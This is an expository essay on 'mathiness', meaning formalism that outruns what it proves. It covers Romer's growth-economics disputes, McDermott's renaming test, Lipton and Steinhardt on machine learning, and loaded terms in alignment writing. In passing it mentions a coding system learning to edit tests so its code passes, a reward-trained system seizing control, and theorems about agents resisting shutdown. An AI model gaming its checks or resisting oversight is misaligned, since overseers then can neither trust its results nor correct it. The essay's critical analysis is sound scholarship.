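# Mathiness and inflated formalism in AI alignment writing

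## Mathiness in economics and formal writing in alignment

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their designers intend, and keep pursuing them as the systems grow more capable. Most of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test how it behaves and look inside it for the cause. A smaller part consists of definitions and theorems, and some readers suspect that much of this mathematics is for show. Economists have already had the same dispute. The growth economist Paul Romer coined the term "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols without tight links between them, so that the mathematics lends authority to claims it does not support. Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, accused several eminent colleagues by name, and machine-learning researchers have since borrowed the word for papers in their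 own field.

People use theorems in alignment because the systems that worry them most, those that would outstrip their overseers at nearly everything, do not exist yet and so cannot be tested. Once such a system is built, testing it might itself cause an accident if it has the wrong aims. A theorem avoids this problem in principle, because if it holds for every agent that satisfies certain conditions, it also holds for any such agent built in twenty years from parts nobody has thought of yet. Agent foundations, the branch of alignment that works this way, looks for mathematical accounts of reasoning, choice and goals in idealised agents.

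The drawback is that there is often nothing to check the result against. The idealised agent may have unlimited computing power, or an opinion about every possible world, and nobody can build one. Researchers can run experiments on present models, but if an experiment disagrees with the theorem, the theorist can answer that present models do not satisfy its conditions, and will often be right. Physicists can eventually test a bad theory against measurements, but in this part of alignment the reader mostly has only the paper, so it matters a lot whether its prose matches what its formulas show.

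### Words, symbols and the world

In a mathematical argument about anything outside mathematics, the words, the symbols and the things they describe must fit together. Suppose a paper defines a function u that gives every outcome a number, calls u the agent's "goal", and proves that an agent that maximises u will resist shutdown under stated conditions. To conclude anything about a trained neural network, a reader must also assume that u matches the everyday meaning of "goal" and that u corresponds to something inside the network. The proof establishes neither. The stated link between each symbol and the thing it stands for is called the mathematical model's interpretation. Without it, the formalism (the symbols, definitions and rules) may contain no errors and still not describe anything in particular.

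In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, Romer uses "capital" as an example of a word well connected to mathematics. Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth represents capital with the variable K. Each year an economy saves a share s of its output Y, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out, so K grows by sY − δK. Romer admires how Solow tied the word to K, and K to both figures in the national income accounts and observable machines and buildings. As a result, "capital" keeps the same meaning throughout the argument, and the theory can be checked against the accounts and found wrong. Romer gives the same credit to Gary Becker for his 1962 work on "human capital", meaning skill that people invest in.

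When symbols are only loosely tied to prose, or a model to the world, a claim's content can change as it passes from one to the other. Romer calls this slippage. A reader may then take the claim in a different sense from the one the author proved.

Not everybody accepted Romer's examples of good practice. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Paul Romer on mathiness* (2015), doubted that economists can measure human capital, since nobody can buy a worker's skill on its own the way they can buy a delivery truck. David Henderson, in Econlib's *Did Paul Romer Just Call for a Witch Hunt* (2020), objected to Romer's treatment of capital more generally. Romer had criticized Joan Robinson, the Cambridge economist who disputed that anyone can measure capital and add it up into a single quantity, and had attributed her campaign to academic politics. Henderson replied that she was right and that her opponents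 eventually conceded the point, although most economists kept aggregating capital because they found it useful.

This objection is awkward for Romer. Robinson was asking what one unit of capital is, and Romer asks the same question about the terms he dislikes. For Solow's K, the answer in practice is the statisticians' figure, but the answer in theory is shakier. Romer came close to granting this in his answer to Smith. In *Ed Prescott is No Robert Solow, No Gary Becker*, he wrote that a theory is like a map: none is perfect, but a coarse, coherent map is still better than scribble. If so, tightness is a matter of degree, and each accusation has to be judged on its details.

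### The papers Romer accused

The accusations grew out of an old dispute about ideas, in which Romer was a party. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once, as with the design of a mobile phone. A machine is rival because only one factory can use it at a time. Suppose output depends on ideas and on rival inputs such as machines and labour. Adding a second factory with the same machines and workers, and the same blueprint, should double output. By Euler's theorem, output then equals the sum of each rival input multiplied by its marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of that input. If every firm is a price-taker, meaning that it treats the market price as beyond its control, competition pays each rival input its marginal product. These payments use up all the output and leave nothing for the person who had the idea. Romer argued that inventions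 in such a world happen only by accident. He therefore moved to models of monopolistic competition, in which an inventor has some power over the price, while his opponents kept the price-taking assumption.

The growth economist Dietz Vollrath, in a post that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* excerpts, put the matter as a choice. Only two of these three statements can be true together:

- Doubling all the rival inputs doubles output.
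- Nonrival inputs receive some part of output.
- Rival inputs earn their marginal product.

Romer drops the assumption that inputs are paid their marginal product. The economists he criticised kept that assumption and dropped a different one, which is a legitimate choice. On Vollrath's reading, the mathiness came from their attempt to hide what they had dropped.

*Technology Capital and the U.S. Current Account* (2010), by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, tries to explain why, in the official figures, the foreign subsidiaries of American companies earn so much more than the American subsidiaries of foreign ones. It attributes much of the gap to "technology capital", the know-how, brands and organisation that a company can use both at home and abroad, and estimates that mismeasurement of such intangibles accounts for over 60 percent of it. Production in the model also requires an input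 called "location". Romer objected that location has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing a person could observe. The word already had a precise meaning in economic geography, so it seems meaningful to the reader here, even though the equations in that field are quite different. McGrattan and Prescott then assert, without explanation, that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population, which implies that one more retiree of seventy adds as much location as one more child of five.

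In a later post, Romer described a worse problem. An earlier paper by the same pair defines a unit of technology capital as a set of technologies, one for each location, but its equations treat technology capital as a quantity that can be two, four or ten. It is not obvious that two sets of technologies are a meaningful amount of anything. The 2010 paper counts Wal-Mart's brand as the first unit and Home Depot's as the second, but by Romer's reading of the equations, Wal-Mart must use a unit for each location, or more than 300 million units.

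To their credit, McGrattan and Prescott use population, which is observable, as a stand-in for location, so their model produces numbers that they compare with official data. But using population only settles how much location a country has. It doesn't explain what location is or why more of it should raise output. Vollrath's explanation is that location is there to stop output from doubling, which is a reason for the modeller to want it and not a fact about the world.

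The case against Michele Boldrin and David Levine is weaker. In *Perfectly competitive innovation* (2008), they argue that competition can sustain innovation without any monopoly power. The innovator is the only seller of a new good in the first period of their model, yet they impose price-taking on this seller. Romer complained that economists have long associated "perfectly competitive" with a well-known body of results, and that the paper uses the phrase for opposite ones. In *Thoughts on Eulers theorem denialism*, Waldmann (2015) distinguished two meanings of price-taking. A firm may take prices as given when it decides how much to sell, or it may be unable to affect them. The two are equivalent for a firm that rationally maximises profit, but a sole seller who accepts the going price is a price-taker only in the first sense.

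David Andolfatto, an economist who had used price-taking in his own growth model, saw it as an assumption Romer dislikes rather than as mathiness. *In after mathiness of discontent* (Andolfatto, 2015) describes price-taking as one of several rules for setting prices in a model, and says he used it because it was convenient. Vollrath's analysis, quoted by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2015) in *Competitive Innovation*, supports the same view. Vollrath notes that Boldrin and Levine treat ideas as valuable only when goods or people embody them. Ideas are then rival goods, so there is no nonrival input to pay for, and price-taking is possible. Boldrin and Levine stated this assumption, and readers can see what follows from it even if they find it absurd. Romer has a stronger case against Boldrin and Levine's loose remarks about rents, which he says seem to invoke known results and are false.

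Romer brought a similar charge against a single sentence by Robert Lucas, his former thesis adviser. Lucas wrote in 2009 that economists know how to include the knowledge held in books, blueprints and machines in a growth model, and know that doing so "does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". Romer argued that any model with a growing variety of capital goods is a counterexample. Andolfatto suggested reading "by itself" as "not necessarily" and wondered why anybody was upset about a dispute over English rather than mathematics.

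The dispute was over the English wording, where Romer had located the fault. In *Why the Mathiness in Lucas (2009) Matters*, Romer replied that the sentence draws attention away from a problem in Lucas's own model. People in that model learn only by meeting someone who knows more, and there is no upper limit to what somebody already knows. Some person is therefore a googolplex times as productive as the average worker. If he wrote down what he knows and sent everyone a copy, output would rise by a factor of a googolplex. The model works only if nobody in it can share knowledge in writing. This is a real problem, and Lucas's sentence does not prepare the reader for it. Romer says Lucas wrote the sentence to hide the problem, but he offers no evidence of that motive beyond the sentence itself.

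### A limit in the wrong order

Romer's most careful example, and the only one a reader can check by hand, concerns a later paper by Lucas and Benjamin Moll, *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (2014). People in its model again learn from those who are ahead of them. Growth can continue forever only if someone is always further ahead, so Lucas and Moll assume that knowledge has no upper bound at the start. This implies that everything anyone will ever know is already known to someone. Because that is hard to believe, they offer another interpretation, which they call observationally equivalent, in which knowledge is bounded at first but new knowledge arrives from outside "at arbitrarily low frequency".

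Write β for the rate at which new knowledge arrives and T for the date at which someone measures the growth rate g. The following function is an illustration and does not come from their model, though it behaves in the relevant way:

g = γ(1 − e^(−βT))

Here γ is the long-run growth rate, say 2%. As T grows with β fixed, e^(−βT) tends to 0, so g tends to γ. But as β shrinks toward 0 with T fixed, e^(−βT) tends to 1, so g tends to 0. With β = 0.001 and T = 50, g is about 0.1%, one twentieth of the long-run rate.

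| Arrival rate β | Growth at T = 50 | Growth at T = 300 | Growth at T = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 1.90% | 2.00% |
| 0.001 | 0.10% | 0.52% | 1.90% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.52% |

Growth climbs towards 2% along each row and falls towards zero down each column. If T grows in proportion to 1/β, βT stays the same and so does growth, which is why 1.90% and 0.52% each appear twice on a diagonal. So by choosing βT, one can hold growth at any value between 0 and 2% as β goes to zero and T goes to infinity. Since g doesn't approach a single number, the double limit does not exist.

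Romer's online *Appendix* states a proposition about the actual model: for any date and any small positive number, growth stays below that number until that date whenever β is low enough. (In the illustration, this follows because g is never more than γβT.) An economy in which knowledge has no upper bound grows at close to 2% once it settles down. An economy waiting for very rare new knowledge hardly grows for centuries, and any statistician could tell the two apart. The two share a limit as time goes to infinity, but no observation at a finite date can refute a statement about that limit. Romer concluded that Lucas and Moll took the limits in the convenient order and wrote as though the order made no difference.

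Lucas and Moll's introduction is more careful than the phrase Romer quotes. They write that the "asymptotic behavior" of productivity in the two models is observationally equivalent, so an alert reader can tell that the claim is about the very long run. But it makes little sense to call asymptotic behavior observationally equivalent, because nobody observes it.

The blog Information Transfer Economics argued that Romer's objection was the real mathiness. It reasoned that the average wait for new knowledge, 1/β, is the only natural unit of time in the model. Letting β shrink first describes an unrealistic economy in which knowledge never arrives. On this view, the sensible case is T much larger than 1/β, where growth is near 2%, as Lucas and Moll say. The argument has some force if β is fixed and T can be chosen freely. But Lucas and Moll wanted to allow an arbitrarily low arrival rate. If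 β is one per thousand years, T much larger than 1/β means many thousands of years of data, and a lower β requires even more. The blog's argument therefore supports the 2% figure but not the claimed equivalence. It does show that the mathematics alone cannot determine which limit to take first. That depends on a decision about what β and T represent, which Lucas and Moll needed to explain to their readers.

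### The market for lemons

Romer worried more about how such papers affect readers of other papers. He compared the result to a market for lemons, where buyers cannot tell good from bad, so the bad drives out the good. In the standard example of used cars, buyers who cannot recognise a dud will pay only an average price, owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. In Romer's version, authors are the sellers, and readers give attention instead of money.

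It takes a great deal of work to write a theory whose words and symbols match, and much less to write one that merely looks that way. While the second kind is rare, Romer reasons, readers mark down every mathematical paper a little but still find it worth checking that the proofs are right, that the words fit the symbols, and that the concepts have some bearing on measurement. After enough disappointments they stop checking. An author who did the work now gets nothing for it, so authors stop doing it too. Only mathiness is left, cheap to produce and good for entertainment, and presenting a model becomes like doing a card trick, where everyone expects some sleight of hand and nobody minds. The cost falls on honest mathematics, which is why Romer counts himself a defender of mathematics in economics. (The argument has an obvious bearing on papers that AI systems can produce at almost no cost.)

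Romer cited a mistake in a 2009 paper by Lucas as evidence that economics was already moving in this direction. A proof in the paper needs α/γ to be less than 1, but the same page has the equation γ = αγ/(γ + δ), with all three quantities positive. Dividing both sides by γ and rearranging gives α = γ + δ, so α/γ is greater than 1 and the proof fails. Romer stressed that the mistake is not a sign of mathiness. Anyone who does mathematics makes such oversights, and they don't depend on vagueness. This one came to light because the symbols were definite enough to reveal a contradiction. He was troubled that colleagues, referees and editors had all let it through, and he inferred that none of them was paying attention to the mathematics, which is a lot to infer from one mistake.

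The Lucas and Moll paper is stronger evidence, but of readers tolerating mathiness rather than failing to detect it. Romer and others told Lucas and Moll about the double limit before publication, and the *Journal of Political Economy* still printed the paper with that analysis in it. In a market for lemons the buyer cannot see the defect, but here several people saw it and said so. Romer acknowledged the possibility of tolerance when he wrote that readers may have come to expect and accept mathiness. Better-informed reviewers would catch defects that now go unnoticed, but they would not stop readers from accepting the ones they already see.

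Nor does anyone know how common the problem was. Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Mathiness*, was sympathetic but thought the claim that mathiness was spreading was "something worth testing", since neither Romer's examples nor his own anecdotes could establish it. In one of those anecdotes, Gans had built a proof on a published theorem that turned out to be false. The people evaluating his paper caught the error, which suggests that some reviewers do check, but the paper containing the theorem has never carried a correction.

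Romer's remedy for mathiness, in *Needs More Math Needs More Cowbell*, is for readers to dismiss a mathematical theory out of hand unless its author presents it clearly enough for them to see what the mathematics adds and to spot-check the words against it.

### How consistently the label applies

Economists quickly adopted the word "mathiness" but disagreed about what it meant. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* post listed six complaints it covered, including irrelevant algebra, politically loaded assumptions, and a preference for internal consistency over relevance. Noahpinion thought the examples looked like a loose collection of bad definitions, bad assumptions, hand-waving and errors. Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Noah Smith, Paul Romer, "Mathiness", and Baking the Politics into the Microfoundations*, took mathiness to mean choosing foundations that guarantee a political result and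 hiding this behind algebra. Vollrath, in Bruegel's round-up *Mathiness in economics*, described "decorative math" as features that an author adds to a simple model without changing its conclusions, but said Romer meant something different.

In *Mathiness and Academic Identity*, Romer responded by narrowing the term "mathiness". He excluded errors, as well as abstract models that may never help anyone understand data. He even thought it reasonable to investigate Lucas's assumption that someone alive already knows everything there will ever be to know. He objected only to a style of writing that lets people draw conclusions that do not follow from the model.

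Romer then narrowed his original definition, which had covered slippage between words and symbols and between theoretical and empirical statements. Information Transfer Economics suggested dropping the second kind, and in *Valid criticism of things I've written about mathiness* he agreed that he would do so if he had it to do over. He does not seem to have revisited his examples afterwards. His complaints that "location" has no unit and that nobody can observe it were about the link between theory and evidence, so they no longer count under the amended definition, and neither does half of his praise for Solow. The charge against McGrattan and Prescott has to rest on the borrowed word and on the unit that is also a set.

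The amendment also answers the best-known attempt to turn the charge of mathiness against Romer's own side. One of his lesser targets was a paper by Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman, which used the formula W/Y = s/g: the ratio of wealth to income equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate. If saving net of depreciation stays fixed, the ratio doubles when growth halves. Drawing on work by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, Romer showed that with net saving fixed at 10% and depreciation at 3%, gross saving would have to rise from about 18% to 25% of income when growth fell from 3% to 1.5%. DeLong replied in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* that the mathiness was in Krusell and Smith, who had set depreciation at 10% a year, against Piketty's estimate of 1% to 2% for the whole economy. At 10%, depreciation would consume 40% of gross output every year in a country whose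 capital is worth four years of output, and 70% in Belle Époque France, where capital was worth seven.

DeLong's arithmetic is right and the figures are absurd, but a badly chosen number makes the model fit the world poorly. The symbol δ still matches the words "depreciation rate", so under Romer's amended definition this is an ordinary mistake, and under the original one it is at least arguable. Two economists on friendly terms looked at the same papers and applied the word "mathiness" to opposite sides.

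The views of the economists Romer accused are known mainly through Romer himself, who is not a neutral source. He writes in *Freshwater Feedback Part 1* that Piketty and Zucman denied doing what he described but agreed that it would have been wrong. He reports that sympathisers of the "freshwater" school, the group around Chicago and Minnesota in which he placed his main targets, mostly accepted the facts but said that everybody does it. His example was Lucas and Moll's "bounded" model, in which knowledge has an upper limit at date zero but at no later date. The sympathisers argued that a careful reader could work this out from the equations, that "bounded" was not strictly false, and that authors need not point out anything that weakens their case. If Romer reports them fairly, they mostly agreed with him about what the text did, but disagreed about what authors are obliged to tell readers.

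Romer did not always use the label so carefully. In *The Assumptions in Growth Theory*, he placed the economist Nick Rowe among the die-hard defenders of price-taking and wrote a mock argument for him about why nonrival ideas do not exist. Rowe protested that he had been doing macroeconomics with monopolistic competition before it was fashionable, a remark reproduced in TheMoneyIllusion's *Further thoughts on Paul Romer*. Romer had also proposed, in *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, that persistent disagreement is a sign that some participants are not committed to the norms of science. Anyone can apply that test to whoever they disagree with, so two sides can accuse each other indefinitely.

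The label "mathiness" is most defensible when the accuser can show that a sentence doesn't match the formula it describes. This can be shown for "observationally equivalent" and the double limit, and for "bounded" and a distribution that is bounded only for a single instant. Chris House, one of the economists in Bruegel's round-up, would add that the mismatch should affect a central feature of the paper, since loose handling of a side issue does little harm and may avoid a long digression. Accusations about motive, politics or unrealistic assumptions don't meet this standard, though they may have other merits.

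Whether a formal alignment paper counts as mathiness depends largely on which version of the definition one uses. A paper about agents that nobody can build is hard to defend under the original definition, because it makes few empirical statements for its theory to match. Under the amended definition, it can use idealisations as strong as Lucas's, provided that "goal" in the conclusion means no more than u meant in the proof.

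## The case that formal writing hides weak content

Nearly forty years before Romer, the computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint about AI research. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A program runs the same way whatever its parts are called, so a researcher who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he set out to show. He may also mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

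### The renaming test

McDermott applied the same test to programs that stored facts as labelled links between words. Such a program might record that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If a computer-generated label replaces the second name, the line becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". The essay *Truly Part of You* replaces all three names, which gives G1071(G1072, G1073). A reader can no longer tell what the line is about, because its meaning came from the English words and the program never used that meaning.

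The test also works on theorems, because renaming the terms does not affect whether a proof is valid. In the earlier example, a paper calls the function u the agent's "goal". If we rename it G0034, the theorem is that an agent that maximises G0034 will resist shutdown under the stated conditions. A reader who wants to apply this to a neural network now has to ask what G0034 is and how anyone would find it there. "Goal" was a suggestive name, a label whose everyday meaning goes beyond what the formal definition supports.

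Solow's K would also keep its meaning if "capital" were renamed G0034. A reader who had never heard the word "capital" could still learn from the theory how G0034 grows, and from the national accounts how statisticians count it. Substituting a meaningless name therefore removes the interpretation only when the author has not stated it anywhere else.

Mitchell argues that these words mislead the public and can shape how experts think about their own systems, even if the people who use them know they are shorthand. She grants that IBM's scientists knew their question-answering program, Watson, did not read the way people do, but IBM still claimed on its website that Watson "understands context and nuance in seven languages". She doesn't measure the effect on experts. Her evidence about the public is better. Researchers named their standard tests after the skills they hoped to measure, such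 as reading comprehension, and when programs beat the human scores, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But programs could score well on many of those tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

### Mathiness in machine learning

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, brought Romer's term "mathiness" into machine learning. They use it for mathematics that obscures or impresses rather than clarifies, and they trace it to the mixing of formal and informal claims. Vague definitions can then hide problems in the theory, while the appearance of technical depth makes weak arguments in the prose look stronger. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced postdoc told him that his paper needed more equations. The postdoc was describing how reviewing works, not endorsing it. Reviewers tend to take equations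 as a sign of depth, even when they find them hard to decipher.

Some papers include what Lipton and Steinhardt call a spurious theorem, which lends authority to a paper although its conclusion does not support the paper's main claims. Steinhardt gives an example from his own earlier work, a paper that discusses "staged strong Doeblin chains". A strong Doeblin chain is a random process with a fixed chance, at every step, of restarting regardless of its current state, so its starting point soon has little effect. Steinhardt admits that the discussion had limited relevance to the learning algorithm he was proposing, though it might have given readers a sense of theoretical depth.

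The better-known example is Adam, a method for training neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to lower their error. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam with strong experimental results and a theorem about convergence in the convex case, where the error surface is shaped like a single bowl. But Adam was meant for neural networks, whose error surfaces have much more complicated shapes. Lipton and Steinhardt therefore thought the theorem was perhaps unnecessary, and its proof also turned out to be wrong.

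These two faults are independent, since a correct proof would still have covered only bowl-shaped functions. The mistake also did little damage to the case for Adam, which rested on experiments. If a theorem can fail without weakening a paper's main claim, it wasn't supporting that claim. Someone could defend the theorem as a check on an easy case, because a method that fails on bowl-shaped functions is suspect on more irregular ones. But then the faulty proof matters a good deal, because it means nobody had done the check.

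Other claims are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal, which makes them difficult to refute. Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points, more than local minima, make neural networks hard to train. At a local minimum every small step increases the error, while at a saddle point some steps increase it and others reduce it. As part of their evidence, they cited a physics paper on Gaussian random fields, a type of random surface, and wrote that in high dimensions all local minima of these surfaces "are likely to have an error very close to that of the global minimum".

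The paper doesn't state a theorem here, though the claim sounds like one. It could mean that the gap between local minima and the global minimum shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, or only that the gap is small for typical settings of the surface's parameters. Lipton and Steinhardt think it is partly a numerical claim of the second kind. A reader who takes it in the first sense will expect bigger networks to bring the gap arbitrarily close to zero, which doesn't follow from the second. Even a precise version would be about random surfaces, and someone would still have to argue that a trained network's error surface resembles one. Lipton and Steinhardt add that Dauphin and colleagues stated more clearly, and tested by experiment, their broader point that minima tend to have lower error than saddle points.

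Lipton and Steinhardt also describe a vague claim that did some harm, although they class it as speculation rather than mathiness. The paper that introduced batch normalization, another training technique, attributed the technique's success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", meaning changes during training in the distribution of signals inside the network. It never specified how to measure these changes. Another paper repeated the explanation as "well-known" before later work cast doubt on it.

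Authors can also cite a sound theorem for something it does not show. Lipton and Steinhardt's example is the no free lunch theorem, roughly that no learning procedure beats any other on average over all possible problems. Authors often invoke it to excuse methods that come with no guarantees, but it does not rule out guarantees for a narrower class of problems. Suppose a program sees the labels of three out of four objects, each labelled 0 or 1. If every labelling is equally likely, the three labels give no information about the fourth, so every rule for guessing it is right half the time. But if all four objects are known to have the same label, the program can predict the fourth with certainty.

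These examples show that mathiness occurs in good papers by able people, but not how often it occurs. Lipton and Steinhardt cite the Adam paper as evidence that spurious theorems are ubiquitous, but a single paper can't show that. They chose their examples mainly from their own work and that of established researchers, to protect junior authors who could not easily answer back, so the examples are not a representative sample. They say they suspect that the problem is growing.

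Lipton and Steinhardt's explanation for this is also speculative, though plausible. Machine learning expanded quickly after about 2012, so each reviewer had more papers to read and fewer reviewers were experienced. Inexperienced reviewers are easier to fool with a spurious theorem, and overworked ones fall back on checklists. A conference normally reviews a paper only once, so a reviewer who rejects a flawed paper with strong results can't be sure the authors will fix it before submitting it elsewhere, and may let it through. The press and investors also reward exciting names. Some readers of their draft objected that a field may make more progress with a fast, untidy literature than with a slow, clean one, and that strict standards can keep out original ideas. Lipton and Steinhardt partly agreed, and said that if an idea can't be shared without breaking their rules, they would rather people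 shared it anyway.

### Whether mathiness needs intent

Lipton and Steinhardt quote Romer's definition but leave out his accusations of academic politics. Repeating those accusations would have been odd, since Lipton and Steinhardt count themselves among the offenders. McDermott ended his memo with similar generosity, writing that most of his colleagues were responsible people who knew how easy it was to go wrong in AI and did good work anyway.

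If mathiness doesn't require intent, it is a fault in the text that leaves a reader more convinced than the mathematics warrants. Anyone can look for this fault by comparing the sentences with the formulas, whereas checking Romer's claim that Lucas meant to hide a problem requires knowing what Lucas was thinking. A charge that doesn't allege intent is also easier to answer, because an author can correct a sentence without admitting to deception.

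Carelessness doesn't explain why nearly all the critics' examples oversell their theorems, since careless authors should undersell about as often. A motive to deceive would explain it, but so would incentives. If reviewers prefer papers with more equations, those papers get published more often, and students learn to write by reading published papers. Decorative theorems then become common even if no author wants to deceive anyone. A student who follows the advice given to Lipton falls between these two cases, because they add equations on purpose to impress reviewers but may sincerely believe everything in the paper.

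Such a student is harder to correct than a cheat, because appeals to honesty won't help someone who has misled himself. The correction has to come from a reader who isn't already convinced, or from a habit such as renaming. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work.

### Suggestive names in alignment

Some alignment researchers make McDermott's complaint about their own field. Much of its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. The usual word for the score is "reward". In one of the simplest methods, each action changes the network's parameters θ by

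Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the network assigned to the action a that it just took, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. α is a small step size and R is the reward. Doubling R doubles the change, and a negative R makes the action less likely.

The reward R determines how far and in which direction the training program moves the parameters. The formula does not imply that the network represents R or wants it. In everyday English, however, a reward is something the recipient wants, so "a system trained with reward will come to seek reward" sounds almost true by definition. If we call R the "update multiplier" instead, the sentence becomes "a system trained with an update multiplier will come to seek a large update multiplier". This is a hypothesis about what training produces, which may be true of some systems but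 has to be shown.

The term "discount rate" causes similar trouble. Many training methods give less weight to later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for less than a twenty-thousandth. The training program uses γ to decide how much credit an action gets for later results. To conclude that the trained system will hardly care about anything 1,000 steps ahead, we would also have to show that the network has some internal way to score its plans, that this score is a sum over time steps, and that the network has copied γ into it. Calling γ a "discount rate" suggests, without an argument, that all three conditions hold.

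"Optimise" can also mean two things. Engineers optimise a network by running a training program that searches for parameters that perform well. The network itself optimises something only if it searches among plans when it runs. A writer who confuses the two meanings turns a fact about how engineers made the network into a claim about how it behaves.

In formal work, a name can take the place of an interpretation that nobody has stated. A theorist may prove something about an "agent" that maximises expected utility, while engineers call whatever reinforcement learning produces an "agent". The theorem then seems to apply to the engineers' system because both use the same word. Lipton and Steinhardt also found an example in the literature on AI risk, an equation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that treats "intelligence" and "optimization power" as if each were a single number. They explain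 that such names are hard to get rid of because, once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, later authors confuse readers whether they use it or replace it.

In *Does anyone's full-time job include reading and understanding...*, a forum discussion about formal alignment research, one commenter said that mathematical gloss on psychological and machine-learning concepts is "more often confusing than enlightening". The commenter gave no examples, so this is only an impression.

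"Proof" can be a suggestive name as well. Before it gets to its theorems, *The Alignment Trap* (2025) offers what it calls "A Proof of Logical Impossibility", which goes roughly as follows:

- People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for complex behaviour.
- Safety rules such as "avoid harm" cannot be written out in full either.
- To teach a model a rule, people must give it comprehensive examples that mark the rule's boundaries.
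- Nobody can produce comprehensive examples without complete knowledge of the rule, which the first step ruled out.

The argument concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, but its last two steps are flawed. People can label photographs of cats without being able to state a rule for what counts as a cat, and a trained model can recognise cats it has never seen. If the argument worked, it would also show that machine learning cannot recognise cats. The conclusion may still hold for "perfect" safety, since no model recognises cats perfectly either. But the paper introduces the argument by claiming that alignment through machine learning is "founded on a fundamental logical contradiction", and falling short of perfection is not a contradiction. The paper shifts between a modest claim that few people would dispute and a dramatic one that the argument does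 not establish.

An error rate that is fine for sorting photographs could be disastrous in a system that runs a power grid. This is a serious worry, but the argument is about how often mistakes happen and how much harm they do, and calling it a logical proof makes it harder to assess.

### Replies to the complaint about names

Some researchers reply that critics should challenge arguments rather than vocabulary. In probability theory, "expectation" means a weighted average, and no competent reader confuses this with the everyday meaning. A critic who thinks a word has misled an author should be able to unpack it and show which step fails. Until then, it's fair to assume that the author isn't confused. This seems right as a rule for accusing people, but it is less help to readers of a long argument, who can tire of keeping both the technical and everyday senses of several words in mind.

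Another suggestion is to ask for a typical example instead of a definition. People often use a word sensibly without being able to define it, so demanding a definition may discredit a sound intuition. Suppose someone claims that "optimisation pressure" makes AI systems cheat. Asked for an example, they might describe a coding system that learns to edit tests because its trainers score it by how many tests its code passes. Both people can then see what is exerting the pressure, and can ask whether the claim still holds when the system can't edit the tests. But examples can also contain loaded words, and a listener may mistake an accidental feature of the example for the general point.

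Precise language can also hide confusion. Someone who finds "agency" too vague might replace it with "trained by reinforcement learning". That is easy to check, but it isn't what people were trying to understand when they talked about agency. Someone else might replace "optimal" with "maximises expected utility relative to the system's beliefs", but they would still have to explain how to tell whether a network has beliefs and how to find them. With a meaningless name like McDermott's G0034, readers can at least see that nobody yet knows what the thing is.

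In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) thinks that calculators and compilers have no goals, but finds it increasingly useful to describe AI agents as having them. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine suggests answering people who object to such descriptions with mathematical definitions of "goal" and "belief" that are precise enough to measure whether a system has them. This would meet McDermott's challenge, because the word "goal" would be justified once researchers could use its definition to identify systems that lack goals.

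Levine describes the properties of a safe AI system with the "intentionally dry" terms legible, steerable and cooperative, though "cooperative" still sounds rather friendly. Levine also reports that many safety researchers feel these terms leave out something essential, and that a more aspirational vocabulary would include words like "love" and "soul". Plain terms therefore have a drawback too, because a definition that people can measure may omit what they cared about.

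Some critics object to more than the vocabulary and argue that much of the case for AI accidents is word games. The use of misleading words doesn't prove this. For example, one argument holds that a powerful system trained with reward would seize control to secure more of it. One can replace "reward" with "whatever led to reinforcement during training" and check each step again. Defenders say the argument still works, while critics answer that the word "reward" made one guess about the system's aims look more natural than the alternatives. They still disagree about what networks learn, a factual question that rewording can't settle.

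Both sides accept that these terms mislead many people, but they disagree about who is misled, and each bases its view on the people it has talked to. Defenders say the confusion is mostly among newcomers, who often learn the arguments in compressed form from people almost as new as themselves. Critics think some of the researchers who coined the terms are confused too.

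## The case that good formal work often looks slight

Some people who do formal alignment work distrust impressive mathematics as much as its critics do. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with agent foundations, wrote that whenever one of MIRI's solutions looked hard, its researchers were "flailing around" and grasping at complicated results to understand a confusing subject slightly better. He thought people who compete to look impressive drift towards difficult proofs to show how intelligent they are. He expected the techniques that end up in a safe AI to have "very simple cores" that take about three paragraphs to explain, and he thought a reviewer who had not spent five years struggling with the problem would believe he could have found the idea himself.

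His colleague Nate Soares published Yudkowsky's email in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), which also contains Soares's replies to reviewers whom a grant-maker had asked to assess some of MIRI's papers.

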